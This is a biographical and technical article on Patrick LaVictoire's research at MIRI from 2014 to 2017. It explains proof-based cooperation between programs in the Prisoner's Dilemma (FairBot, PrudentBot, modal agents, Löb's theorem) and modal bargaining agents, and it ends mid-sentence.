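# Patrick LaVictoire at MIRI, 2014 to 2017: modal agents, MIRIx and the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

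## The problem, the theorem and LaVictoire's route to MIRI

Patrick LaVictoire is a mathematician who became a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in March 2015 and had left by July 2017. MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which in those years worked on the technical problem of making future, highly capable AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. LaVictoire's main result in this field predates the job and was joint work with Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano, Benja Fallenstein, Marcello Herreshoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), the six showed that two computer programs with access to each other's source code can cooperate by proving theorems about each other, in a game where self-interest normally leads both sides to betrayal. LaVictoire later tried the method on bargaining, wrote a primer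 on the theorem behind it, and helped organise MIRI's outside study groups and its public research forum.

### The game and its source-code version

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the one-shot version, they play only once. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
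|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gains a point by defecting. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 instead of 2, and if Column defects, Row gets 1 instead of the 0 that game theorists call the sucker's payoff. Column faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each from mutual cooperation.

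Arguments that rational players should cooperate anyway go back at least to Rapoport in the 1960s. Barasz and colleagues take their version from Howard (1988). The table uses Howard's payoffs of 2 and 1, and the 3 and the 0 could be any numbers above 2 and below 1, respectively. If Row and Column are equally rational and in the same position, they will reach the same decision, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Only the two matching outcomes are then possible, and Row should prefer the one that has a payoff of 2. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning "superrationality".

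Decision theorists dispute this argument. They usually reply that Row's choice does not cause Column's, and that Row still does better by defecting if Column's choice is held fixed. The argument also doesn't cover opponents who think differently from Row. The game theorist Ken Binmore raised something like this second objection in the 1980s, when he argued that a rational player has to cope with hypotheses about an opponent other than "he reasons as I do". Binmore suggested modelling the players as computing machines that exchange their own code before play. He still thought cooperation was irrational, but the exchange of code turned out to be the useful part of his proposal.

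With that exchange, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. The program receives the opponent's source code as input and returns C or D, and the player who wrote it collects the payoff. The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium, since no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot, but this leaves the players no better off than in the original game.

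A program called CliqueBot does improve on it, by cooperating if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. (The definition is not circular, because a program can reconstruct its own text, which programmers call quining.) If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, Column's CliqueBot defects and Row gets at most 1, so Row has no reason to switch. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which means it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 found the construction independently. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), note that McAfee gave a formula in the language of recursion theory while Howard wrote a program in BASIC. Tennenholtz rediscovered the construction in 2004 and observed that it is an equilibrium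 of the game of submitting programs.

CliqueBot compares the texts of programs and ignores what the programs do. If two people write CliqueBot in different programming languages, or with different schemes for encoding programs as numbers, the versions defect against each other, although each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An author could give the program a list of acceptable opponents, but then two programs could cooperate only if their authors had anticipated each other, and all the reasoning about whom to trust would happen before the game starts.

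LaVictoire and colleagues concede that agents, even artificial ones, would rarely be able to read each other's source code. But they argue that real agents normally have some information about one another, which much of applied game theory neglects, and that complete access is the limiting case and a reasonable place to start.

A more flexible program might run its opponent and see what happens. This works against CooperateBot or DefectBot, but it fails when two such programs, X and Y, play each other. To decide, X runs Y on X's code, the simulated Y runs X on Y's code, and so on without end, so neither program gets an answer. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge avoid the regress by looking for a consistent pair of actions, in which each strategy's output is the right response to the other's. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting pairings have several such solutions and others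 have none, so the approach does not determine what a program should do.

### Peano Arithmetic and Löb's theorem

You can find out what a program will do without running it by proving what it will do. CooperateBot, for example, has a single line of code, and a short argument from that line shows that it cooperates with everybody. A search through all proofs up to some fixed length also ends, unlike the nested simulations.

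Making this precise requires a formal system for the proofs, and Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA describes only numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, and programs can be coded the same way. The claim "program X returns C when given the code of Y" then becomes a statement of arithmetic, as does the claim "there is a proof of φ in PA", where φ is any statement of arithmetic. Logicians write the second claim as □φ and read the box as "it is provable that".

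PA can express claims about its own proofs, including the claim that it is consistent, but it cannot prove that claim if it is consistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The claim is written ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ¬ for "not". Adding it to PA as a new axiom gives a stronger system, PA+1. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency either, so adding that as an axiom gives PA+2, and so on. PA itself is PA+0.

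DefectBot shows why these extra levels matter to programs that reason about one another. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects against any X, but it does not prove that *there is no PA proof* of DefectBot cooperating with X. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, because it has the axiom that PA is consistent, and a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates would contradict PA's proof that it defects. So a program that needs to prove what its opponent will *fail* to prove generally has to reason in a stronger system than the opponent does.

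The result that makes cooperation possible is one that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

If PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA proves φ. The same holds for any system that includes PA.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. This seems odd at first, because everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so □φ → φ is true for every φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry, the theorem was a surprising answer to a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, which is true but which PA does not prove. Henkin asked about the reverse, a sentence B for which PA proves that B holds exactly when B is provable. B could apparently be either true and provable or false and unprovable.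 But one direction of the equivalence is □B → B, so by Löb's theorem PA proves B, and B is true.

In *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (2015), LaVictoire illustrates the theorem with the false statement 2+2=5. If PA proved "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5", then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2+2=5 and would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove the conditional. Because PA refutes 2+2=5, the conditional is equivalent to "2+2=5 is not provable", which is equivalent to the consistency of PA. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

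Conversely, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives a short proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding ¬φ to PA yields a consistent system. This system proves ¬φ, so by the conditional it also proves that φ is not provable in PA. That statement is equivalent to "PA together with ¬φ is consistent", so the new system proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. PA must therefore prove φ.

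Two programs that each wait for evidence of the other's cooperation are much like Henkin's sentence, in that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem stable. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and Löb's theorem implies that FairBot cooperates with itself. LaVictoire traced the algorithm to a 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work first appeared. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, a Google engineer in Zurich.

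### From ergodic theory to MIRI

LaVictoire came to these questions from another part of mathematics. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Patrick LaVictoire* entry, he received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010 under Michael Christ, with a thesis on pointwise ergodic theorems. These theorems concern whether the average of a quantity approaches a limit as one keeps sampling it from a changing system. The MaRDI portal's *Patrick La Victoire* page lists five papers, dated 2008 to 2012, all on this subject or related topics in analysis.

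By 2012 LaVictoire was a postdoctoral researcher in Madison, Wisconsin, and was following attempts on LessWrong to turn informal decision theories into mathematics. This work is unusually well documented because MIRI asked many of the people involved who had contributed what, and published their answers as *Robust Cooperation* (2014). In December 2011 Slepnev had posted a model, developed with Vladimir Nesov, that formalized Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The model relied on a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops. Two months later Nisan Stiennon, a graduate student at Stanford, applied Slepnev's formalism to proving cooperation in Peano Arithmetic.

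These posts prompted LaVictoire to attempt the same for timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Under that theory, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, which is similar to the argument from the two students. LaVictoire described his attempt in a series of posts, *Decision Theories*, which treated the rival theories as computer programs competing in a tournament. By April 2012 he thought he had succeeded.

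Few people in the field responded. LaVictoire was in the San Francisco Bay Area that July for a Center for Applied Rationality workshop, and sought out Yudkowsky, Stiennon, Christiano and others to discuss the idea. They encouraged him to continue. In August Slepnev found that the program, by then called Masquerade, had a fatal flaw of the kind Löb's theorem produces. LaVictoire repaired it in September by letting Masquerade move up through stronger formal systems, and began to draft the paper. Slepnev also insisted on results about optimality. LaVictoire proposed a definition of an optimal program, and in October noticed that Masquerade did not satisfy it.

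The paper already had a draft, and a problem, about six months before the event usually credited for it, MIRI's second workshop on logic, probability and reflection in April 2013. LaVictoire introduced the paper as one of three projects from that workshop, though he added that its origins lay in earlier discussions on LessWrong. MIRI's March 2013 announcement of the workshop lists twelve participants for the opening part, from 3 to 11 April, including all six future authors. It gives LaVictoire's affiliation as the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

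The workshop changed the work a great deal. LaVictoire began by teaching the others how Masquerade worked, and their adjustments to it led to the general idea of a modal agent. A modal agent is a program whose action depends only on what can be proved about its opponent's actions against it and against simpler programs of the same type. Barasz and Herreshoff, both Google engineers at the time, wrote software that works out what two modal agents will do against each other. Near the end, Christiano devised PrudentBot, which MIRI calls in some sense the "star" of the paper. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and others also contributed.

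LaVictoire added these results to the draft and announced the preprint on LessWrong in June 2013. At a workshop in September, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that one of the claims about optimality was harder to prove than LaVictoire had expected. Herreshoff worked on a repair, but it made the section too long for a minor result, so LaVictoire cut the claim. In December, Fallenstein noticed that the draft lacked a proper proof that the actions of two modal agents depend only on their logical descriptions, and supplied the missing steps. LaVictoire posted the corrected paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2014.

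A shorter version followed at a workshop of AAAI-14, the 2014 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. MIRI announced its acceptance in May, in a post titled *New Paper* (2014). The short version keeps FairBot and PrudentBot but leaves out the general theory of modal agents. The long paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate how much each contributed, but the short one lists LaVictoire first. It gives his employer as Quixey, a company in Mountain View, California, and lists only two of the six authors, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, under MIRI.

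LaVictoire joined the staff more than a year after the long paper came out. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) says that the institute hired him as a research fellow in March 2015, and MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) gives the same month. The group was very small, with four full-time technical researchers by the count in MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015), up from one at the start of 2014. When the mathematician Andrew Critch arrived in September 2015, MIRI's newsletter introduced him as the institute's fifth research fellow. *Patrick LaVictoire*, a short profile on the website Arbital, gives LaVictoire's main subjects at MIRI as decision theory, corrigibility (the design of AI systems that let people correct them) and logical counterfactuals, which concern what would follow if a fixed program returned something other than what it does return.

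## How modal agents cooperate by proof

### FairBot and the Löbian circle

FairBot receives the source code of an opponent X and searches for a proof in PA that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. The definition refers to FairBot itself, which quining allows, as it does for CliqueBot. The search has no length limit, so nobody could run this version. LaVictoire and colleagues treat such agents as programs that can ask an oracle whether PA proves a given statement. A version that only searches proofs up to a fixed length behaves the same way in the matches below if the limit is high enough.

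Suppose two people write FairBot separately, in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". With ∧ for "and", the proof that both statements hold has five steps:

1. PA proves □A → B and □B → A. These are just the definitions of the two programs: each cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
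2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. PA also proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call this pattern a Löbian circle. If the two programs are identical, A and B are the same statement, and the proof needs only one application of Löb's theorem, to □A → A. The authors call this "a tidy logical accident" and prefer the longer proof, which doesn't rely on A and B being the same.

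The two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Both systems only need to prove everything provable in some common system, such as PA, that can carry out the five steps. The two systems can even contradict each other, as when one FairBot uses PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other uses PA+¬Con(PA), which adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

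The argument for mutual cooperation has no counterpart for mutual defection, even though two FairBots that defected because neither search found a proof would also be behaving as written. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, so a proof that one program cooperates leads to a proof that the other does. It defects only when it finds no such proof. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would therefore have to prove that a certain proof does not exist, and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. Reversing the rule reverses the result. If two programs defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect.

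FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, because FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the same argument to every program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates with it. If the proof search is unlimited, a consistent proof system is not enough. PA+¬Con(PA) is consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but its extra axiom, which states that PA is inconsistent, is false. A FairBot using that system would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent. That program always defects, so FairBot would get the sucker's payoff.

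### Why cooperating with CooperateBot is a fault

PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates too and gets 2 points instead of the 3 it would get by defecting. Some people would call this a virtue because FairBot repays trust, but Barasz and colleagues reply that we are too quick to picture CooperateBot as a person, and they give a deliberately silly example.

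You have a cold and are deciding whether to go out. You would rather stay at home and infect nobody. But the virus has a "choice" too. It could mutate and make you so ill that you end up in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak. Cold viruses are very unlikely to do this. The payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is playing CooperateBot. Hardly anyone would feel bound to "cooperate" in return by going out and infecting their friends, as thanks to the virus for not making them sicker.

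The world isn't already divided into agents and everything else. If you interpret what might have happened broadly enough, almost anything that doesn't harm you can count as a CooperateBot. LaVictoire's LessWrong post announcing the paper by Barasz and colleagues used the example of a rock that happened not to fall on you, to which you owe no concessions.

The argument has two exceptions. A virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly would be worth negotiating with. If you cared about the virus as much as about your friends' health, your payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues note that both exceptions fit people much better than viruses, so the argument gives little support to exploiting a trusting human. It shows only that a program should take the third point in this game, where the payoffs already include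 everything its author cares about.

### PrudentBot

LaVictoire's earlier program Masquerade defected against CooperateBot, but it failed to cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found nothing better until Barasz and Herreshoff had written their software for working out matches. The better agent was PrudentBot, which cooperates with X if two searches both succeed:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
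- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first search makes PrudentBot unexploitable, for the same reason that FairBot is. The second tests whether X's cooperation depends on getting cooperation in return. CooperateBot fails this test because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

As a formula, with X(Y) short for "X cooperates with Y", PrudentBot's rule is

> PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

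The box always refers to provability in PA, so the formula expresses provability in PA+1 as provability in PA on the assumption ¬□⊥, the extra axiom of PA+1.

### Working out a match on a chain of worlds

You can work out how these agents play without searching for proofs. Provability logic (GL), the modal logic of provability in PA, has a method for this that is much like a truth table. It uses a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each formula is true or false at each world, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all lower worlds. For the formulas that describe these matches, the value eventually stops changing as you go up the chain, and that final value gives the agent's actual action.

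World 0 has no worlds below it, so every statement with a box in front is true there, even □⊥, which means that PA proves a contradiction. From world 1 upwards □⊥ is false, so the axiom of PA+1 holds. The axiom of PA+2 holds from world 2, and so on. The low worlds represent situations in which one of these systems is inconsistent. In reality they are all consistent, so only the persisting value counts. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, an online post about these matches, suggests that the worlds can also be pictured with the top one as reality, the next as you imagining your opponent, and the one below that as your imagined opponent imagining you.

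FairBot's match against itself reduces to p ↔ □p, where p is the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself. At world 0, □p is true, so p is true. The only world below world 1 is world 0, where p is true, so □p and p are both true at world 1. The same step works at every later world, so FairBot cooperates with itself. Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □⊥, which is true at world 0 and false from world 1 on, so FairBot defects.

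Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's first search succeeds at every world, because CooperateBot always cooperates. The second succeeds only where □(¬□⊥ → ⊥) is true, with the final ⊥ standing for the false claim that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. The part in brackets is true at world 0, where ¬□⊥ is false, and false at every later world. The whole formula is true at a world if the part in brackets is true at every lower world, so it is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. PrudentBot therefore defects, and PA+2 proves that it does.

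| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Action of the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | true | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | true | true | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | true | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | true | true | true | cooperates |

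The last row depends on the one above it. When PrudentBot faces itself, its second search looks for a proof that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, assuming ¬□⊥. PrudentBot "cooperates" with DefectBot only in world 0, which the assumption rules out. The second search therefore succeeds everywhere, leaving p ↔ □p, as for FairBot. The same reasoning applies to PrudentBot's match against FairBot and leaves a Löbian circle between the two programs.

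These are the results for all four agents, with the row agent's action first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
| **DefectBot** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **FairBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

With the original game's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, PrudentBot earns 3, 1, 2 and 2 across its row, and FairBot earns 2, 1, 2 and 2. Arbital's *Modal combat* concludes that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, which is true against these four opponents but not against all, because some modal agents cooperate with FairBot and defect against PrudentBot.

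PrudentBot needs the step up to PA+1 to cooperate with itself. Suppose both searches used PA. The second condition would become □¬X(DefectBot), with no assumption to rule out world 0. This weaker PrudentBot "cooperates" with DefectBot at world 0, so ¬X(DefectBot) is false there when X is the weaker PrudentBot itself. □¬X(DefectBot) is therefore false from world 1 on, and the program defects against itself. In terms of proofs, the program defects against DefectBot only because PA does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove that it lacks such a proof. The weaker version fails to cooperate with FairBot for the same reason.

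PrudentBot's second search could also use a system stronger than PA+1. Barasz and colleagues point out that using PA+n with a much larger n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe, because only the first search protects it from exploitation.

### Modal agents in general

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a wider class. An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k, and a formula φ of provability logic, such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

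> X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

Every variable in φ must appear inside a box, so X can act only on what is provable about Z's actions. A rank-0 agent considers only how Z acts towards X. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, with the formulas ⊤ (always true), ⊥ and □p. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it also considers how Z acts towards DefectBot. The ranks prevent a regress in which two agents' definitions refer to each other.

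When two modal agents meet, each one's action appears in the other's formula. Substituting one formula into the other gives an equation of the form p ↔ φ(p), with every p on the right inside a box. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that such an equation has a solution that does not contain p, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. The outcome therefore depends only on the two formulas, not on the programming languages or other details of the source code.

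The boxes are essential here. Without them, p ↔ p has two solutions and p ↔ ¬p has none, which was the trouble with looking for consistent pairs of actions. With them, the value at each world depends only on lower worlds, so you can fill in the chain from the bottom and never face a choice. Take a contrary agent that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, an example that Arbital works through against FairBot. If the two agents responded directly to each other's actions, no pair of actions would be consistent. On the chain, FairBot's cooperation is true at world 0 and false afterwards, while the contrary agent's is false at worlds 0 and 1 and true from then on. FairBot defects and the contrary agent cooperates. (Arbital finds the right formula for the contrary agent's action but mistakenly calls it false.)

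Uniqueness can also show that two different-looking rules are equivalent. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* builds on a suggestion by Critch and proposes a FairBot that cooperates if it can prove "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". If f stands for this program's cooperation and x for the opponent's, the rule is f ↔ □(□f → x). The original FairBot's answer, □x, solves this equation, and by the theorem every other solution is equivalent to it, so the new program is equivalent to the original FairBot. A follow-up post from July 2026 gives this result in its title.

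The fixed-point theorem also comes with a procedure for finding the solution, which let Barasz and Herreshoff verify the paper's examples with a Haskell program. *A primer on provability logic* notes that deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the work can grow very quickly with the formula's length. The formulas for these agents are short, though, and the program was fast enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised proof-based cooperation in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and have automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

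Modal agents also respond only to what their opponents do, not to how their opponents' code is written. Barasz and colleagues call two agents behaviourally equivalent if PA proves that they act alike against every opponent. In GL, provably equivalent statements are interchangeable, even inside a box, so a modal agent's formula has the same value for two equivalent opponents. CliqueBot defects against reworded copies of itself, so it is not a modal agent of any rank.

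Barasz and colleagues prove that every rank-0 agent that cooperates mutually with FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so no rank-0 agent can do as well as PrudentBot, which refers to DefectBot. Let X have the formula φ(p), where p stands for the statement that the opponent cooperates with X. Against CooperateBot, p is true, so X's action is φ(⊤). Against FairBot, p is □X(FairBot), because FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that X does. If X and FairBot cooperate, PA proves X(FairBot) and can also prove that it has done so. This makes □X(FairBot) provably equivalent to ⊤, so X's action against FairBot is also φ(⊤). X therefore treats the two opponents alike, because it can take into account only whether the opponent provably cooperates with it, and both do.

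The theorem also applies to some later attempts to simplify PrudentBot. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, one reader called the choice of DefectBot "a little hacked", because what matters is how the opponent would respond if PrudentBot itself defected. The post's author proposed a version that considers the opponent twice, once assuming a proof that PrudentBot cooperates and once assuming a proof that it defects, but later found that this version and FairBot no longer cooperated. The new rule refers to the agent's own action as well as the opponent's, but Barasz and colleagues show that references to the agent's own action can always be eliminated without raising the rank. The agent therefore has rank 0, and since it defects against CooperateBot, it cannot cooperate mutually with FairBot.

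## Where modal agents fall short, and the attempt to make them bargain

PrudentBot improves on FairBot, but when Barasz and colleagues looked for a meaningful definition of "best" that some modal agent would satisfy, they did not find one.

### Why no modal agent is best

The simplest definition of an optimal agent would require it to earn as much against each opponent as any other agent could. No program X satisfies this definition, because somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Modal agents can single out X only by its behaviour, not by its text. If two modal agents X and Y act differently against even one modal agent, some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y.

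TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot, so CooperateBot earns 2 points from it and PrudentBot only 1. PrudentBot earns less because it defects against DefectBot, which is the sensible choice in that match.

Because of an agent called JustBot, no modal agent could meet even a weaker definition that ignored such punishments and asked only for the right decision in each match. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot follows the same rule, so the two are behaviourally equivalent, and no modal agent can treat them differently or exploit JustBot. But a program can exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else. JustBot finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, cooperates with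 it, and gets the sucker's payoff. The most profitable policy is therefore to cooperate with FairBot and defect against JustBot.

Some opponents are also too slow for a given agent to predict. For each number n, WaitFairBotₙ cooperates with X if PA+n is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBotₙ. PA+n is consistent, but on the chain of worlds this condition makes WaitFairBotₙ defect at every world from 0 to n, just as DefectBot does. At world n+1 it cooperates only if X cooperated at world n. If X did not, WaitFairBotₙ defects there and at every later world.

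Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on that action at some height in the chain. If n is greater than that height, nothing up to world n distinguishes WaitFairBotₙ from DefectBot, so the agent defects against both and loses the chance of mutual cooperation with WaitFairBotₙ. A FairBot that searched for proofs in PA+(n+1) would succeed against this opponent, but not against a WaitFairBot with a large enough delay.

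Barasz and colleagues still thought PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents it was likely to meet, because nobody trying to win would submit TrollBot or JustBot. They left open whether that judgement could become a formal criterion.

The search for one continued in later posts about an agent facing a decision problem alone. Fallenstein studied a modal version of updateless decision theory, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. If it searches for proofs in a strong enough system, it achieves the best possible result on any problem where the outcome provably depends only on the action taken. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, PA with a strong enough consistency axiom is sufficient.

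LaVictoire and Herreshoff then showed that this result fails when the environment *predicts* the agent's action. In one problem, the environment rewards the agent if PA proves that the agent takes action a. In the other, it rewards the agent if PA proves that the agent takes action b. Always taking a succeeds in the first problem and always taking b succeeds in the second, but no modal agent succeeds in both. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so a modal agent takes the same action there in both problems. If that action is a, PA cannot prove that the agent takes b in the second problem, because PA proves only what holds at every world. FairBot is an environment of this kind, since it rewards only cooperation that it can prove.

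### Bargaining over what is fair

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious deal, mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues noted that in other games, agents like FairBot would face several possible deals and have no way to choose between them. LaVictoire took up this problem in a 2015 post, *Modal Bargaining Agents*.

An agent can offer a deal by following the rule "if I can prove that you will do your part, I will do mine, and otherwise I will play the Nash equilibrium". If both agents offer the same deal, they reach it through Löbian cooperation. If they insist on different deals, both proof searches fail and they get only the equilibrium payoffs. Offering a series of deals doesn't help, because a shrewd opponent will accept only the one that suits it best.

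The Nash bargaining solution is a well-known proposal in game theory for what counts as a fair deal. It is the feasible deal that maximizes the product of the players' gains over having no deal. Changing the units of either player's payoffs doesn't change which deal this is. But other theorists defend other solutions, so an agent should expect to meet opponents who disagree with it about fairness. Splitting the difference between the two views would reward whichever agent exaggerated its view more.

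Yudkowsky suggested that in such disagreements, each agent should pick the deal it considers fair, then accept any feasible deal that gives its opponent no more than the fair deal would. In an example from the comments on LaVictoire's post, the feasible payoffs to agents X and Y fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 2). X's payoff is listed first, and (0, 0) is what they get if they make no deal. X thinks (3, 2) is fair, so X accepts deals that give Y at most 2. Y thinks (2, 3) is fair, so Y accepts deals that give X at most 2.

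| Deal | X accepts | Y accepts |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | yes | no |
| (2, 3) | no | yes |
| (2.5, 2.5), the Nash bargaining solution | no | no |
| (2, 2) | yes | yes |

The best deal acceptable to both agents is (2, 2). Because they disagree, each gets half a point less than in the Nash bargaining solution, but both do far better than with no deal.

Neither agent can gain by exaggerating what it considers fair, because its view of fairness affects only what its opponent gets. If X had considered (2.5, 2.5) fair, the outcome would have been (2, 2.5), with X's payoff unchanged and Y's half a point higher. Yudkowsky also proposed tilting the limits slightly, so that an agent that makes a more extreme claim gets less. The rule extends to games with more players, where each player gets the smallest amount that any other player considers fair for that player.

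Generous players cause a different problem. If two people are dividing a dollar and each thinks the other should have all of it, both accept every division and still have to choose one. Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, suggested that each agent reject any deal that gives either side more than that agent thinks is fair. That leaves a single best deal, but here it gives both players nothing, which one commenter compared to setting the dollar on fire.

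### Matching the proof levels

To turn Yudkowsky's rule into a modal agent, LaVictoire first had to replace the infinitely many feasible deals with a finite grid. The grid lines run through the payoffs of the best available combinations of pure strategies. In the example, this leaves (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2) and the no-deal point.

The agents also have to look for each deal in the same formal system. Suppose X looks in PA for a proof that Y agrees to deal P and, if that search fails, looks in PA+1 for a proof that Y agrees to deal Q. Y accepts only Q. If Y looks in PA for a proof that X agrees to Q, they reach no deal, because PA cannot prove that X's search for P fails and so cannot prove that X will choose Q. If Y looks in PA+1 instead, they agree on Q.

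Fallenstein's remedy was to give both agents the same ordered list of grid points, starting with those furthest from the no-deal point. For the Nth point, each agent searches for a proof of agreement in PA+N, unless it finds that point unacceptable and skips it. With the list (3, 2), (2, 3), (2, 2), X searches at levels 1 and 3, and Y at levels 2 and 3. The searches at levels 1 and 2 fail because only one agent makes each. At level 3 both agents search for agreement on (2, 2), and a Löbian circle gives them that deal.

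But the agents must then agree on a list before they can reach a deal, while two FairBots can cooperate without agreeing on anything beforehand. The commenters tried to reduce what the agents had to share. One proposed that each agent try several natural-looking orderings at successive proof levels until the two happened to try the same one. Another replaced the grid with a descending list of target values for the product of the two payoffs. The agents would then need to share only that list, which they could build from its largest value and the number of steps. With targets of 6, 4 and 0, the example again ends at (2, 2).

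Someone asked why the agents shouldn't tell each other beforehand what they consider fair. The reply was that any shared information should be something the agents could find in their environment, such as an obvious ordering of the payoffs. In a further proposal, each agent draws acceptable deals at random, strongly preferring those that favour itself, and tests the nth draw in PA+n, so the agents don't need a shared list. The first deal that both test at the same level will probably be close to the one Yudkowsky's rule selects, though the method needs another technical assumption.

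The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, has since pursued an approach that also doesn't require the parties to agree on what is fair. It studies "safe Pareto improvements", changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The group warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could lock in commitments that rule out such improvements.

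### Programs with limited time

Barasz and colleagues were confident that their agents would behave the same way with a limit on proof length, because logicians already knew bounded variants of Löb's theorem. Critch (2016) considered the question still open and worked out a proof in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. He thanks LaVictoire, among others, for help checking the ideas, and credits Christiano's belief that such a result should exist as a strong influence.

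Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length, measured in characters. Critch's theorem states:

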